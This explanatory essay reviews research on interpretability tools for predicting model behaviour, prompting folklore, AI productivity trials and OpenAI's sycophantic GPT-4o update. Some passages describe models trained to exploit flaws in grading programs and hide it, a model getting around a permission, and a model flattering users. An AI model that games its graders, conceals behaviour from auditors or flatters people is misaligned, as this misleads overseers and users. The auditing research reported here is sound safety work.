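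The 30% threshold also leaves out rare behaviours, including many of the edge cases that experienced users find most revealing. The researchers chose it because 30 answers give too noisy an estimate of how often less common behaviours occur.

### Three tools against a plain reader

The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by 50 points or more, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. Even the false claims were plausible, since the investigating agent had considered each one worth testing.

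Another AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Its score is the transcript-only baseline. Other versions of the agent could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The agent chooses a passage and asks whatever it likes.
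- A natural-language autoencoder describes the activations at a chosen token in ordinary sentences.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active features at a chosen token, each with a short label.

The agents could read activations but not change them. An experiment determined the right answer to each claim, so an agent that could steer the model or edit the prompt could have come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

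The table gives each agent's AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma. AUROC is the chance that the agent assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Agent making the predictions | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
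| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any agent's score, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. To find an arrangement that helped, the researchers varied how many times Opus could consult a tool and how many tokens it could look at, but the score never rose by more than 0.004, well within the margin of error. They also left another Claude model running overnight to improve the instructions for each tool. The result was the same on a second model, Qwen3-8B, and on the full set of claims before the researchers removed the vague or muddled ones.

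The baseline score of 0.81 left plenty of room for improvement, so the transcripts hadn't simply given the answers away. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the baseline rose to 0.87, so the researchers looked separately at the claims the plain reader had been unsure about. The baseline on those was 0.78, and the tools still didn't help. Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to avoid without running the experiment, so nobody knows how high a perfect tool could score.

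### Why the tools did not help

The agents did take the tools into account. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than four in five of these changes were towards "this edit will have no effect". As a result, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The tool made Opus more sceptical of both true and false claims without making it better at distinguishing them.

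To know whether an edit matters, the agent needs to know what caused the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement that the first caused the second for only 3 of 479 true claims. A judge who didn't know which claims were true found at least one vaguer supporting hint for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones.

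Finding a hint therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.47 ÷ 0.30, or about 1.6, close to that of the lax test described earlier. On its own, a hint would raise a reader's confidence in a claim from 50% to 61%. It should raise the confidence of someone who has read the transcript by less, because most of the hints repeat what the transcript shows. Adding the hints to the plain reader's predictions raised the AUROC by 0.001.

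The tools did help in some individual cases. Gemma once recommended MiniLM, a program that cannot write text, for building a chatbot. The agent was evaluating the claim that Gemma would change its answer if the prompt added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's output contained no sign that Gemma distinguished between programs that can write and programs that can't, and the agent correctly concluded that the reminder would make no difference.

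In another case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name was the default setting of a different tool listed in the prompt, and Gemma stopped using it once the default changed. The agent without the autoencoder had noticed that the name appeared only there. The agent with the autoencoder concluded that Gemma had picked the name because xQc is famous, since the autoencoder's descriptions were full of famous streamers. Gemma may well have associated "xqc" with celebrities, but that association didn't cause it to look up the channel.

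The researchers offer a few possible explanations. Activations may record what a model represents but not how one thing leads to another, in which case researchers would need to study the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training. The information may instead be in the activations, but current tools don't extract it. Or the agents may need more practice with the tools.

Reading the transcript can also mislead. In one prompt, Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 answers, and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When an agent moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. A user who trusted the reasoning would have had the wrong explanation, but could have found the right one without access to activations, by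 reordering the list and counting how often Qwen chose the show.

### Who the plain reader was

The baseline in this study was an AI agent, Opus 4.8, reading a single transcript. An experienced user remembers hundreds of other conversations with the same model, so the result doesn't show whether such a user would do better or worse than Opus, or whether a tool would help them. Karvonen and colleagues have released their claims, so anyone could find out by asking experienced users to give a probability for each of fifty claims.

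The study tested whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the results of experiments on Qwen3-8B, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same results. If Qwen could use private information about its own workings, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did. It predicted no better, and neither did Llama when the researchers swapped the roles. Other researchers had found such an advantage with the same two models on a narrower task, so the question is still open. For now, there is little reason to prefer a model's account of why it did something to a well-informed outsider's.

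### How far the result applies to real audits

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on tests and risks, with each major new model. In these reports, it often uses interpretability tools to study questions that nobody can check directly, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't write that. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues discuss how trying to answer such questions differs from predicting the effects of edits.

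Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or a strange choice in a short story, whereas auditors care more about behaviours like writing code to fool a grader, which may have a clearer internal pattern. Auditors also tend to make claims about what the model believed, for instance that it knew its code was hiding misbehaviour, rather than about what it would have done under another prompt. They often take their readings after the model has acted, and they may focus on cases where the tool produced something unusually specific.

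These differences could make the tools more useful in audits than in the study. But concentrating on striking cases can also mislead, because a tool that sometimes invents details will produce a few striking cases by chance.

Claims about what a model believed often also imply that the belief caused its behavior. If Anthropic reports that a model thought its way of getting around a permission was legitimate, readers are reassured because they assume the model wouldn't have done it without that belief. The tools didn't help with this kind of causal claim in the study. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on tool outputs should count only as "suggestive evidence" until someone tests them experimentally.

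They also acknowledge that most case studies in system cards have no comparison with plain transcript reading, so it is generally impossible to tell how much the tools added. Even if a system card is right that a tool confirmed what the transcript suggested, the reader won't know whether the tool contributed any evidence. The researchers suggest that future reports separate what was visible in the transcript from what only the tool revealed. An easy way to do this would be for someone to write down their conclusions from the transcript before anyone looks at the activations.

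They add that corroboration can be valuable in itself. Its value depends on whether the tool and the reader tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a sceptic thinks a claim is 20% likely, and the transcript supports it with a likelihood ratio of 4. The sceptic moves to 50%. If a tool then supports the claim with a ratio of 3 and its errors are independent of the reader's, the sceptic moves to 75%. If the tool only restates the transcript, the sceptic should stay at 50%. CHIVE's results are close to the second situation, at least for simple behaviours. Corroboration should be worth more when there is reason to think a model's text is misleading, because the activations may then contain something the text leaves out.

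### Studies in which internal access helped

Karvonen and colleagues chose their tools because each had succeeded in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden trait and investigators try to find it. In the best-known game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that score answers during training, and to avoid revealing this. Four teams investigated the model without being told its objective, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. Because only one team lacked this access, and the other three had the training data as well as the internals, the game can't show how much the internal tools contributed by themselves.

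In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later gave the same misaligned model to AI agents. Agents with a natural-language autoencoder identified the root of the misalignment more effectively than agents without one, and could succeed without seeing the training data.

The researchers build the autoencoder from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a set of activations *h* into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone, giving *ĥ*. Training minimises the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², and the finished versions recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The idea is that a description must contain a lot of information about the activations if the second copy can rebuild them from it. But training doesn't directly reward truth,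 and the descriptions often include invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and put more trust in claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens.

A third study, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), examined 33 models trained on something narrow, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The researchers fed 10,000 samples of ordinary web text to each model and to the original it was made from, then averaged the difference between their activations over the first five tokens. The differences reflected the narrow training even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a model trained to love cats, they corresponded to words such as "cat" and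 "kitty". When the researchers added the difference to that model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it started writing about a "cozy cat coffee".

An agent based on GPT-5 then had to identify each model's special training. With the activation differences, it did more than twice as well at identifying the general subject as an agent that could only chat with both models, and over 30 times as well at identifying the details. Grades ran from 1 to 5, so the 30-fold figure can't be a ratio of average grades. It probably compares how often the agents reached a high grade, and that ratio can become very large when the chat-only agent almost never succeeds.

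| Study | What the investigator had to work out | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, 2025 | A planted hidden objective | One team that could only chat | Three teams with internal access and training data succeeded; the baseline team failed |
| Minder and colleagues, 2025 | The subject of a narrow training course | An agent that could only chat | Over 2 times better on the subject, over 30 times on details |
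| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2026 | The root of a planted misalignment | Agents without the autoencoder | Better with the autoencoder |
| Karvonen and colleagues, 2026 | Whether an edit changes an ordinary behaviour | An agent that read the transcript | No improvement |

### Planted traits and natural ones

Tools succeeded in the three studies where someone had planted a trait in the model and failed in the one where nobody had. Karvonen and colleagues think the planting explains the difference. Narrow training leaves a concept in the activations that wouldn't otherwise be there. If a model was trained to keep a word secret, for example, an investigator can list the concepts active as it begins its answer and pick out the one that appears nowhere in the conversation. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually some feature of the prompt, which the reader can already see.

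The best evidence for this comes from an experiment by Minder and colleagues. When they mixed unrelated text into the special training, the traces mostly disappeared. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between studies because they changed the training and kept the method of reading activations the same. But the mixing sometimes also made the models worse at learning the trait, and a weaker trait should be harder to find anyway.

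The studies differ in other ways that could explain the pattern. Minder's agents had to search for a trait that could have been about anything, while CHIVE's agents had the relevant transcript and a specific claim to judge. A tool may help people think of an explanation without helping them choose between explanations. Minder's agents could also use a comparison with the original model, which CHIVE's tools didn't provide.

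In at least one case, a tool seemed to help researchers look for the cause of a behavior that nobody had planted on purpose. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to examine the training data, where they found prompts that somebody had translated into English without translating the answers. No reader could have seen this cause in the transcript.

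Karvonen and colleagues questioned whether the tool had been necessary. They wrote short descriptions of four such discoveries, leaving out the causes, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 for their five best guesses at what they were. Both models were too old for the autoencoder paper to have been in their training data. Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data in its first three guesses in 10 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in 6 of 10. Across all four discoveries, the right cause was in the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

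This is a useful check on the claim that interpretability tools are good for generating ideas, as Neel Nanda hopes the Jacobian lens will be. The guessers did not have the benefit of hindsight, but the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have included the details that turned out to matter. There were also only four cases. Still, checking three guesses against the training data takes little work, so a laboratory could reasonably ask for guesses first and use the tool when the guesses fail.

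For experienced users, the most relevant difference may be whether a trait shows up in conversation. If it does, users can notice it, and the tools seem to add little to a careful reading. But ordinary use won't reveal a trait that stays hidden until some rare trigger. To find out whether the tools work because the traits were planted, researchers could collect odd behaviours that arose by accident in training and, once they know the causes, test both kinds of agent on them.

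### Labels that people assign by eye

Some of the tools also depend on informal judgement. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, describes how researchers label the features in a sparse autoencoder. They feed a large amount of text through a model, collect the passages that go with each repeated pattern of activity, and have a person or an AI assistant read each group of passages and write a label. In the CHIVE study, the agents with a sparse autoencoder read labels that an AI had written this way, so their poor results could be partly due to the labels rather than the features.

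A label for a neuron, one of the small units that make up a network, can look right and still be wrong. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in an early language model. These sentences often had an obvious theme, but the top sentences from a different collection of text could suggest a different, equally obvious theme for the same neuron. Anyone who looked at only one collection would be confident in a label that described the collection as much as the neuron.

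A neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and nobody could find a single theme. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explained in 2023 that researchers called such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they have several meanings. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neuron activations. For example, "dog" might be neuron A at half strength with neuron B off, and "apple" might be A at full strength with B at half. If so, reading one neuron at a time would not work, which is a large part of why researchers turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders.

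Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish this view. On 15 October 2026, he argued in an essay, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", that he and others had misread the evidence. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything* (2026), Cammarata describes opening the grid of cat and car images, which he had seen hundreds of times, and for the first time spending a few seconds wondering what they might have in common. He decided that the neuron detects V shapes.

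This reading fits the neuron's responses to other images better than "cats and cars" does. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. If Cammarata is right, experts looked at the same pictures for years and agreed on the wrong description. Their experience didn't help because they saw no sign in their work that the description was wrong.

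He makes a similar argument about language models, writing that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". He thinks a neuron often starts with one meaning and gains related ones, which he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another appeared to mix the letters "pr" with web addresses in code and passages of Bengali, until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words there too.

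A neuron can push in either of two directions, and Cammarata counts each direction as a "neuron pole." In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He could previously interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model.

Mowshowitz thinks the work is important but warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The figures come from different models, and Cammarata now has much better AI assistants. The Hindustan Times article gives a fairer comparison: Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The margin of error for that sample is only about four percentage points, but the result could depend far more on how strictly he judges whether a neuron has "one main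 meaning".

Nanda's main objection concerns that decision. He called the work interesting but said that its definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. In the "do it yourself" neuron, Cammarata sees one meaning with an offshoot, while a stricter judge could count a spelling pattern and a phrase as two meanings. They would have to agree on a rule for counting meanings before more data about the neuron could settle the disagreement.

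A looser rule also makes it easier to find a theme where there isn't one. The newsletter Hyperdimensional illustrates Cammarata's idea with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which Italy produces. The example is meant to show that seemingly unrelated things can have something in common. It also shows how a determined person could connect almost any set of objects, since Italy produces many other things that the neuron might not respond to.

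Nanda also worries that people may understand some of what a neuron does without having the complete picture, because neurons work in combination. This problem would remain even if every label were accurate. Hindustan Times reports the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks.

Some OpenAI employees called the essay historic, while one observer whom Mowshowitz quotes noticed that interpretability specialists were much calmer about it. Most of them were reacting to examples that Cammarata had chosen. He calls the audit preliminary and has promised a companion paper with the technical details.

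Other researchers could test the neuron labels themselves, because Qwen3-32B is openly available. They could pick neurons at random, have one group write the labels, and give each label to people who have never seen the neuron. Those people would sort new passages into ones that should activate the neuron and ones that shouldn't. As a baseline, others would sort the same passages using a label from a different neuron. If the borrowed labels worked almost as well, the original labels would be too vague to count as explanations.

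## Users' beliefs about models in controlled experiments

Many beliefs about language models concern only what the models do. Users tell each other that a model gives better answers if they say "please", promise it a tip or threaten it, and that it saves them hours of work. A researcher can test such claims without examining the model's activations, by changing one thing, keeping everything else the same and comparing the results.

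### "Please" against "I order you"

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from Ethan Mollick's group at the Wharton School, tested the effect of politeness in prompts. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhDs in the relevant subject get about 65% of them right. One version of the prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question". The researchers asked each question 100 times with each wording.

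They then counted how many questions each model got right every time, at least 90 times out of 100, or more often than not. Across the two models and three standards, only one of the six comparisons between wordings showed a significant difference. GPT-4o mini scored 6.6 percentage points higher on the more-often-than-not standard when asked politely. On the same standard, GPT-4o scored 4 points higher when given orders, but that difference was not significant.

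Wording made a large difference on some individual questions. For GPT-4o, one wording beat the other by 61 points on one question and lost by 63 on another. With 100 answers per wording, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 7 points, so chance can't explain these gaps. The report lists the ten largest differences in each direction, and they nearly cancel out. Together they would move the average over 198 questions by less than half a point.

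A careful user can come to believe in a prompting trick that does nothing on average. Suppose a model answers the user's question correctly 80% of the time with "please" and 20% of the time with "I order you". If the user tries each wording once, there is a 64% chance that only the polite one works and a 4% chance of the reverse. Trying each wording ten more times would make the pattern clearer. The user would be right that "please" helps on that question, but wrong to expect it to help on the next one, where it may do harm. Repeating the same question can't reveal this mistake, so the user would need to test both wordings on many other questions.

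Another common piece of advice, telling the model how to format its answer, did better. When the researchers left this instruction out, the share of questions the model got right all 100 times fell by about 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12 for GPT-4o mini. The share it got right more than half the time hardly changed, so the instruction seems to have made the answers more consistent without helping on questions the model usually got wrong. Meincke and colleagues expect the effect to vary with the model and the setting.

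### Insults and threats

If one question can swing by 60 points, a test with few questions can easily mislead. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported that GPT-4o answered more accurately when insulted. They began each of 50 multiple-choice questions with a phrase ranging from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Over ten runs, accuracy rose steadily with rudeness. A statistical test found that the 4-point gap between the extremes was very unlikely to be chance, but a gap that size amounts to only two of the 50 questions.

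Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a longer paper also called *Mind Your Tone*, ran the 50-question test again in February 2026.

| Tone | GPT-4o, first test | GPT-4o, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The gap between very rude and very polite prompts shrank to 0.4 points, and neutral prompts fell from the middle of the ranking to the bottom. The original statistical test accounted only for variation in scores between runs, not for an update to GPT-4o or a small change in the prompts, either of which could have changed the answers to two questions.

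The longer paper also used 570 questions from 57 subjects and added flattery and threats, such as "I will destroy you" for a wrong answer. The table gives accuracy for five of the seven tones.

| Model | Neutral | Polite | Very rude | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 81.1% | 78.0% | 78.1% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
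| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 73.0% | 67.0% | 60.5% | 64.2% |

Threats raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered the accuracy of the other three models by 2, 7 and 11 points. A user of Gemini 2.5 Flash and a user of GPT-5-nano could therefore disagree about threats and both be right about their own model. The belief that tone matters holds up for some models, but this table doesn't support a general rule about which tone to use. Tone had a small average effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash but larger effects within individual subjects. In the most sensitive subjects, including law and formal logic, accuracy varied by 18 to 23 points between the best and worst tones, though that is only about two of the ten questions per subject.

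*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very rude prompts with neutral and very polite ones on GPT, Gemini and Llama models. Very rude prompts led to lower accuracy in 27 of 36 comparisons and higher accuracy in 5. Most of the differences were small, and Gemini's accuracy varied less than that of the other models. The results suggest that insulting a model is more likely to reduce its accuracy slightly than to improve it.

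These results are not a fair test of janus's claim that Claude Opus 4.7 works worse for people who treat it with hostility. The comparisons used models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the hostility was a sentence or two before an exam question. Janus was describing how people treat a model while they work with it, so a fair test would need whole working sessions.

### Promising a tip

In late 2023, social media posts spread the belief that models perform better when offered money. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) took its tipping prompts from one such post and tested offers from $1 to $1,000 on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, along with a prompt that ended with a statement that there would be no tip.

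Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), who are economists, tested the idea in *Artificial Effort* on 23 newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They wanted to know whether people in online experiments could get an AI to do their tasks. The eight tasks included adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and solving small sudokus. Each model attempted each task 20 times, with a new puzzle every time. One prompt promised $0.50 per correct answer, and another stated that there was no payment.

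Average accuracy was 68.6% with the promise of a bonus and 68.1% without it. When the prompt also told the model that it was a human participant, accuracy was 68.6% with or without the promise. Each average covers 3,680 answers, so the experiment could have missed an effect of one or two percentage points, but it would probably have detected one large enough for a user to notice. However, the models already scored 90% or more on half of the tasks, so a bonus could not have helped much there.

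The promise seemed to help some models on some tasks and hurt them on others. Most of these differences were within 10 points, or two answers in 20. Chance often produces differences that large, so these results are weaker evidence than the differences Meincke and colleagues found by asking the same question 100 times. But Belotti and colleagues used a new puzzle each time, so they couldn't have detected effects on single puzzles.

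They overstate the case when they explain the result by saying that a model always performs a fixed calculation, whatever the user promises in the prompt. Each token takes roughly the same amount of calculation, but a prompt can change how many tokens a model writes.

### What tone does change

*Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 570 questions, each asked ten times per tone. The model got 88.7% right and averaged 1,366 tokens with polite prompts, compared with 89.0% and 1,199 tokens with rude ones. A user would have been right to think that politeness led to longer exchanges, but wrong to take the extra length as a sign of better answers.

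Praise and other warm language can also make a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026), every positive emotional prompt tested had this effect, while negative prompts made almost no difference. The study used one model, and its conclusion says the result may not apply to others. If it does, users who are always warm towards a model may think the model is wise partly because it agrees with them more.

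Emotional language might still improve accuracy if someone could tell when to use it. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) describes EmotionRL, a system that selects an emotional framing for each input and improved results more reliably than fixed emotional prompts did on average. This fits the Wharton finding that wording matters a lot on some questions but in no consistent direction. A user who adds the same phrase to every prompt, however, isn't adapting the framing to the question.

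### GPT-4 in December

In December 2023, some users thought that ChatGPT had become lazy, and a few suggested that it had learned from its training text that people do less work before the holidays. Rob Lynch, a developer, tested this "winter break hypothesis" on GPT-4 Turbo with a single programming prompt, changing only the date in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation. The average length of 477 answers was 4,298 when the date was in May and 4,086 when it was in December. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a million.

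Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported the difference as 5%. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* reported that another researcher, Ian Arawjo, then failed to reproduce the result and said the difference was too small for users to notice anyway.

Lynch's figures support Arawjo's second point. If the lengths followed a bell curve, his p-value implies that a randomly chosen May answer would be longer than a randomly chosen December answer about 59% of the time. Someone comparing a few chats could easily see the opposite. A researcher would need about 140 answers for each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, so a smaller replication could miss it by chance.

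But the original result was also weaker than its p-value suggests. Lynch used hundreds of answers to one prompt, which is like asking one of the Wharton questions hundreds of times. Any change to that prompt's wording might alter the length of the answers, and "December" might have lengthened the answers to a different prompt. He also tried only two months. To support a claim about holidays, he would have needed to test many prompts with all twelve months and find shorter answers around the holidays for each prompt.

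Users could have been right that ChatGPT was doing less but wrong about why. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the change wasn't intentional, but that isn't evidence that the date had an effect.

### How much time developers thought they saved

Programmers quickly learn whether a model's code runs, but rarely how long the job would have taken without the model. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial to investigate this, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on the large open-source projects they worked on.

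The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours on average. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. For nearly all the tasks, the researchers then chose at random, with equal odds, whether to allow AI. When it was allowed, most developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with AI features. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result.

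| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured result ran from 2% to 39% more time. The simple averages showed a 34% increase, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for this using the developers' forecasts.

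At the measured rate, a job that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 minutes with it. A developer who thinks AI saved 20% of the time must believe the job would have taken about 149 minutes without it, rather than 100.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long and which short. Their forecasts for single tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks took. The measured result depends partly on working times that the developers reported themselves, but reporting how long a job took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions.

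Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, reviewing it and doing nothing visible. Some said that AI made the work less tiring, and they may have mistaken ease for speed, but Becker and colleagues found only mixed evidence that they had traded speed for ease.

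Inexperience with the tool doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. According to the paper, the figure shouldn't be applied to other work. These developers knew their projects unusually well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code, so AI had less to offer than it might on a new or unfamiliar project.

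### The follow-up and its missing tasks

The 19% slowdown was measured in early 2025. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

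METR calls the data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

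An experiment can miss much of AI's benefit if developers hold back some tasks. For example, if AI halves the time needed for five of ten one-hour jobs and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds three of the jobs that AI would speed up, the measured saving is only 14%.

METR therefore thinks that its raw results probably understate the benefit, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this partly on conversations with developers, but its first trial showed that their impressions can be badly wrong. Developers' refusal to do paid work without AI is better evidence that they value it, but they could value it for making the work more pleasant rather than faster. The belief that AI saves time may well have become true without users getting any better at estimating how much it saves.

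In a survey from February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how it phrased the question. METR expected the figure for speed to be higher, since people use AI for jobs that wouldn't be worth doing without it. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour that would once have taken a week, but the chart may add little to the project.

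People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains, and METR's own staff reported the smallest of any group. The experienced users may have learned to get more out of AI, or they may have become more enthusiastic. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff gave lower answers because they knew about the earlier trial. The survey didn't measure anyone's output, so it can't settle either question. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated the value they were adding.

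### Predicting where a model will succeed

Users also have to guess which tasks they can trust a model with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make that guess in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, in which people saw what a model had got right or wrong and judged where else it might succeed. These judgments followed consistent patterns that a computer program could predict.

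The models didn't always succeed where people expected them to. As a result, a more capable model, such as GPT-4 at the time, could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, especially when mistakes mattered more. For example, a user might see a weak model fail often and trust it with only 40 easy questions out of 100, of which it gets 2 wrong. A stronger model that gets 85 of the 100 right might impress the same user enough to be trusted with all of them. The user would then rely on 15 wrong answers instead of 2, and the error rate on the questions they gave the model would rise from 5% to 15%.

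Long practice might correct this, because experienced users have seen more of a model's odd failures. It might also make things worse, if what they learned about an old model no longer holds for its replacement. The METR results don't show which is true, because they compare experienced and less experienced users on the time or value they gained, not on how well they predict a model's answers. A researcher could use Vafa and colleagues' method to compare the predictions of people who have spent ten hours with a model against those of people who have spent a thousand.

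Experiments have so far supported users' beliefs about a model's manner more than their beliefs about accuracy, causes or time saved. Users can see in a transcript that a model writes longer answers or agrees more readily, but not whether threats make it more accurate or how much time it saved. However, only a few experiments support the beliefs about manner, mostly on older models, and none tested the detailed claims about character that long-term users care about most.

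## When users and company measurements disagreed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had done well on the company's measurements, but some of its own testers had doubts. Three days after the release, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it flattered people.

### The update that flattered people

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked its updates. It ran each new version on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, which it calls offline evaluations, and ran safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users. Experienced staff also spent a long time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls vibe checks. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing how they rated and used it with how others rated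 and used the old one.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, so they had no score to support their concern. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back on the testers' impressions alone, and released it because users had liked it.

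The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

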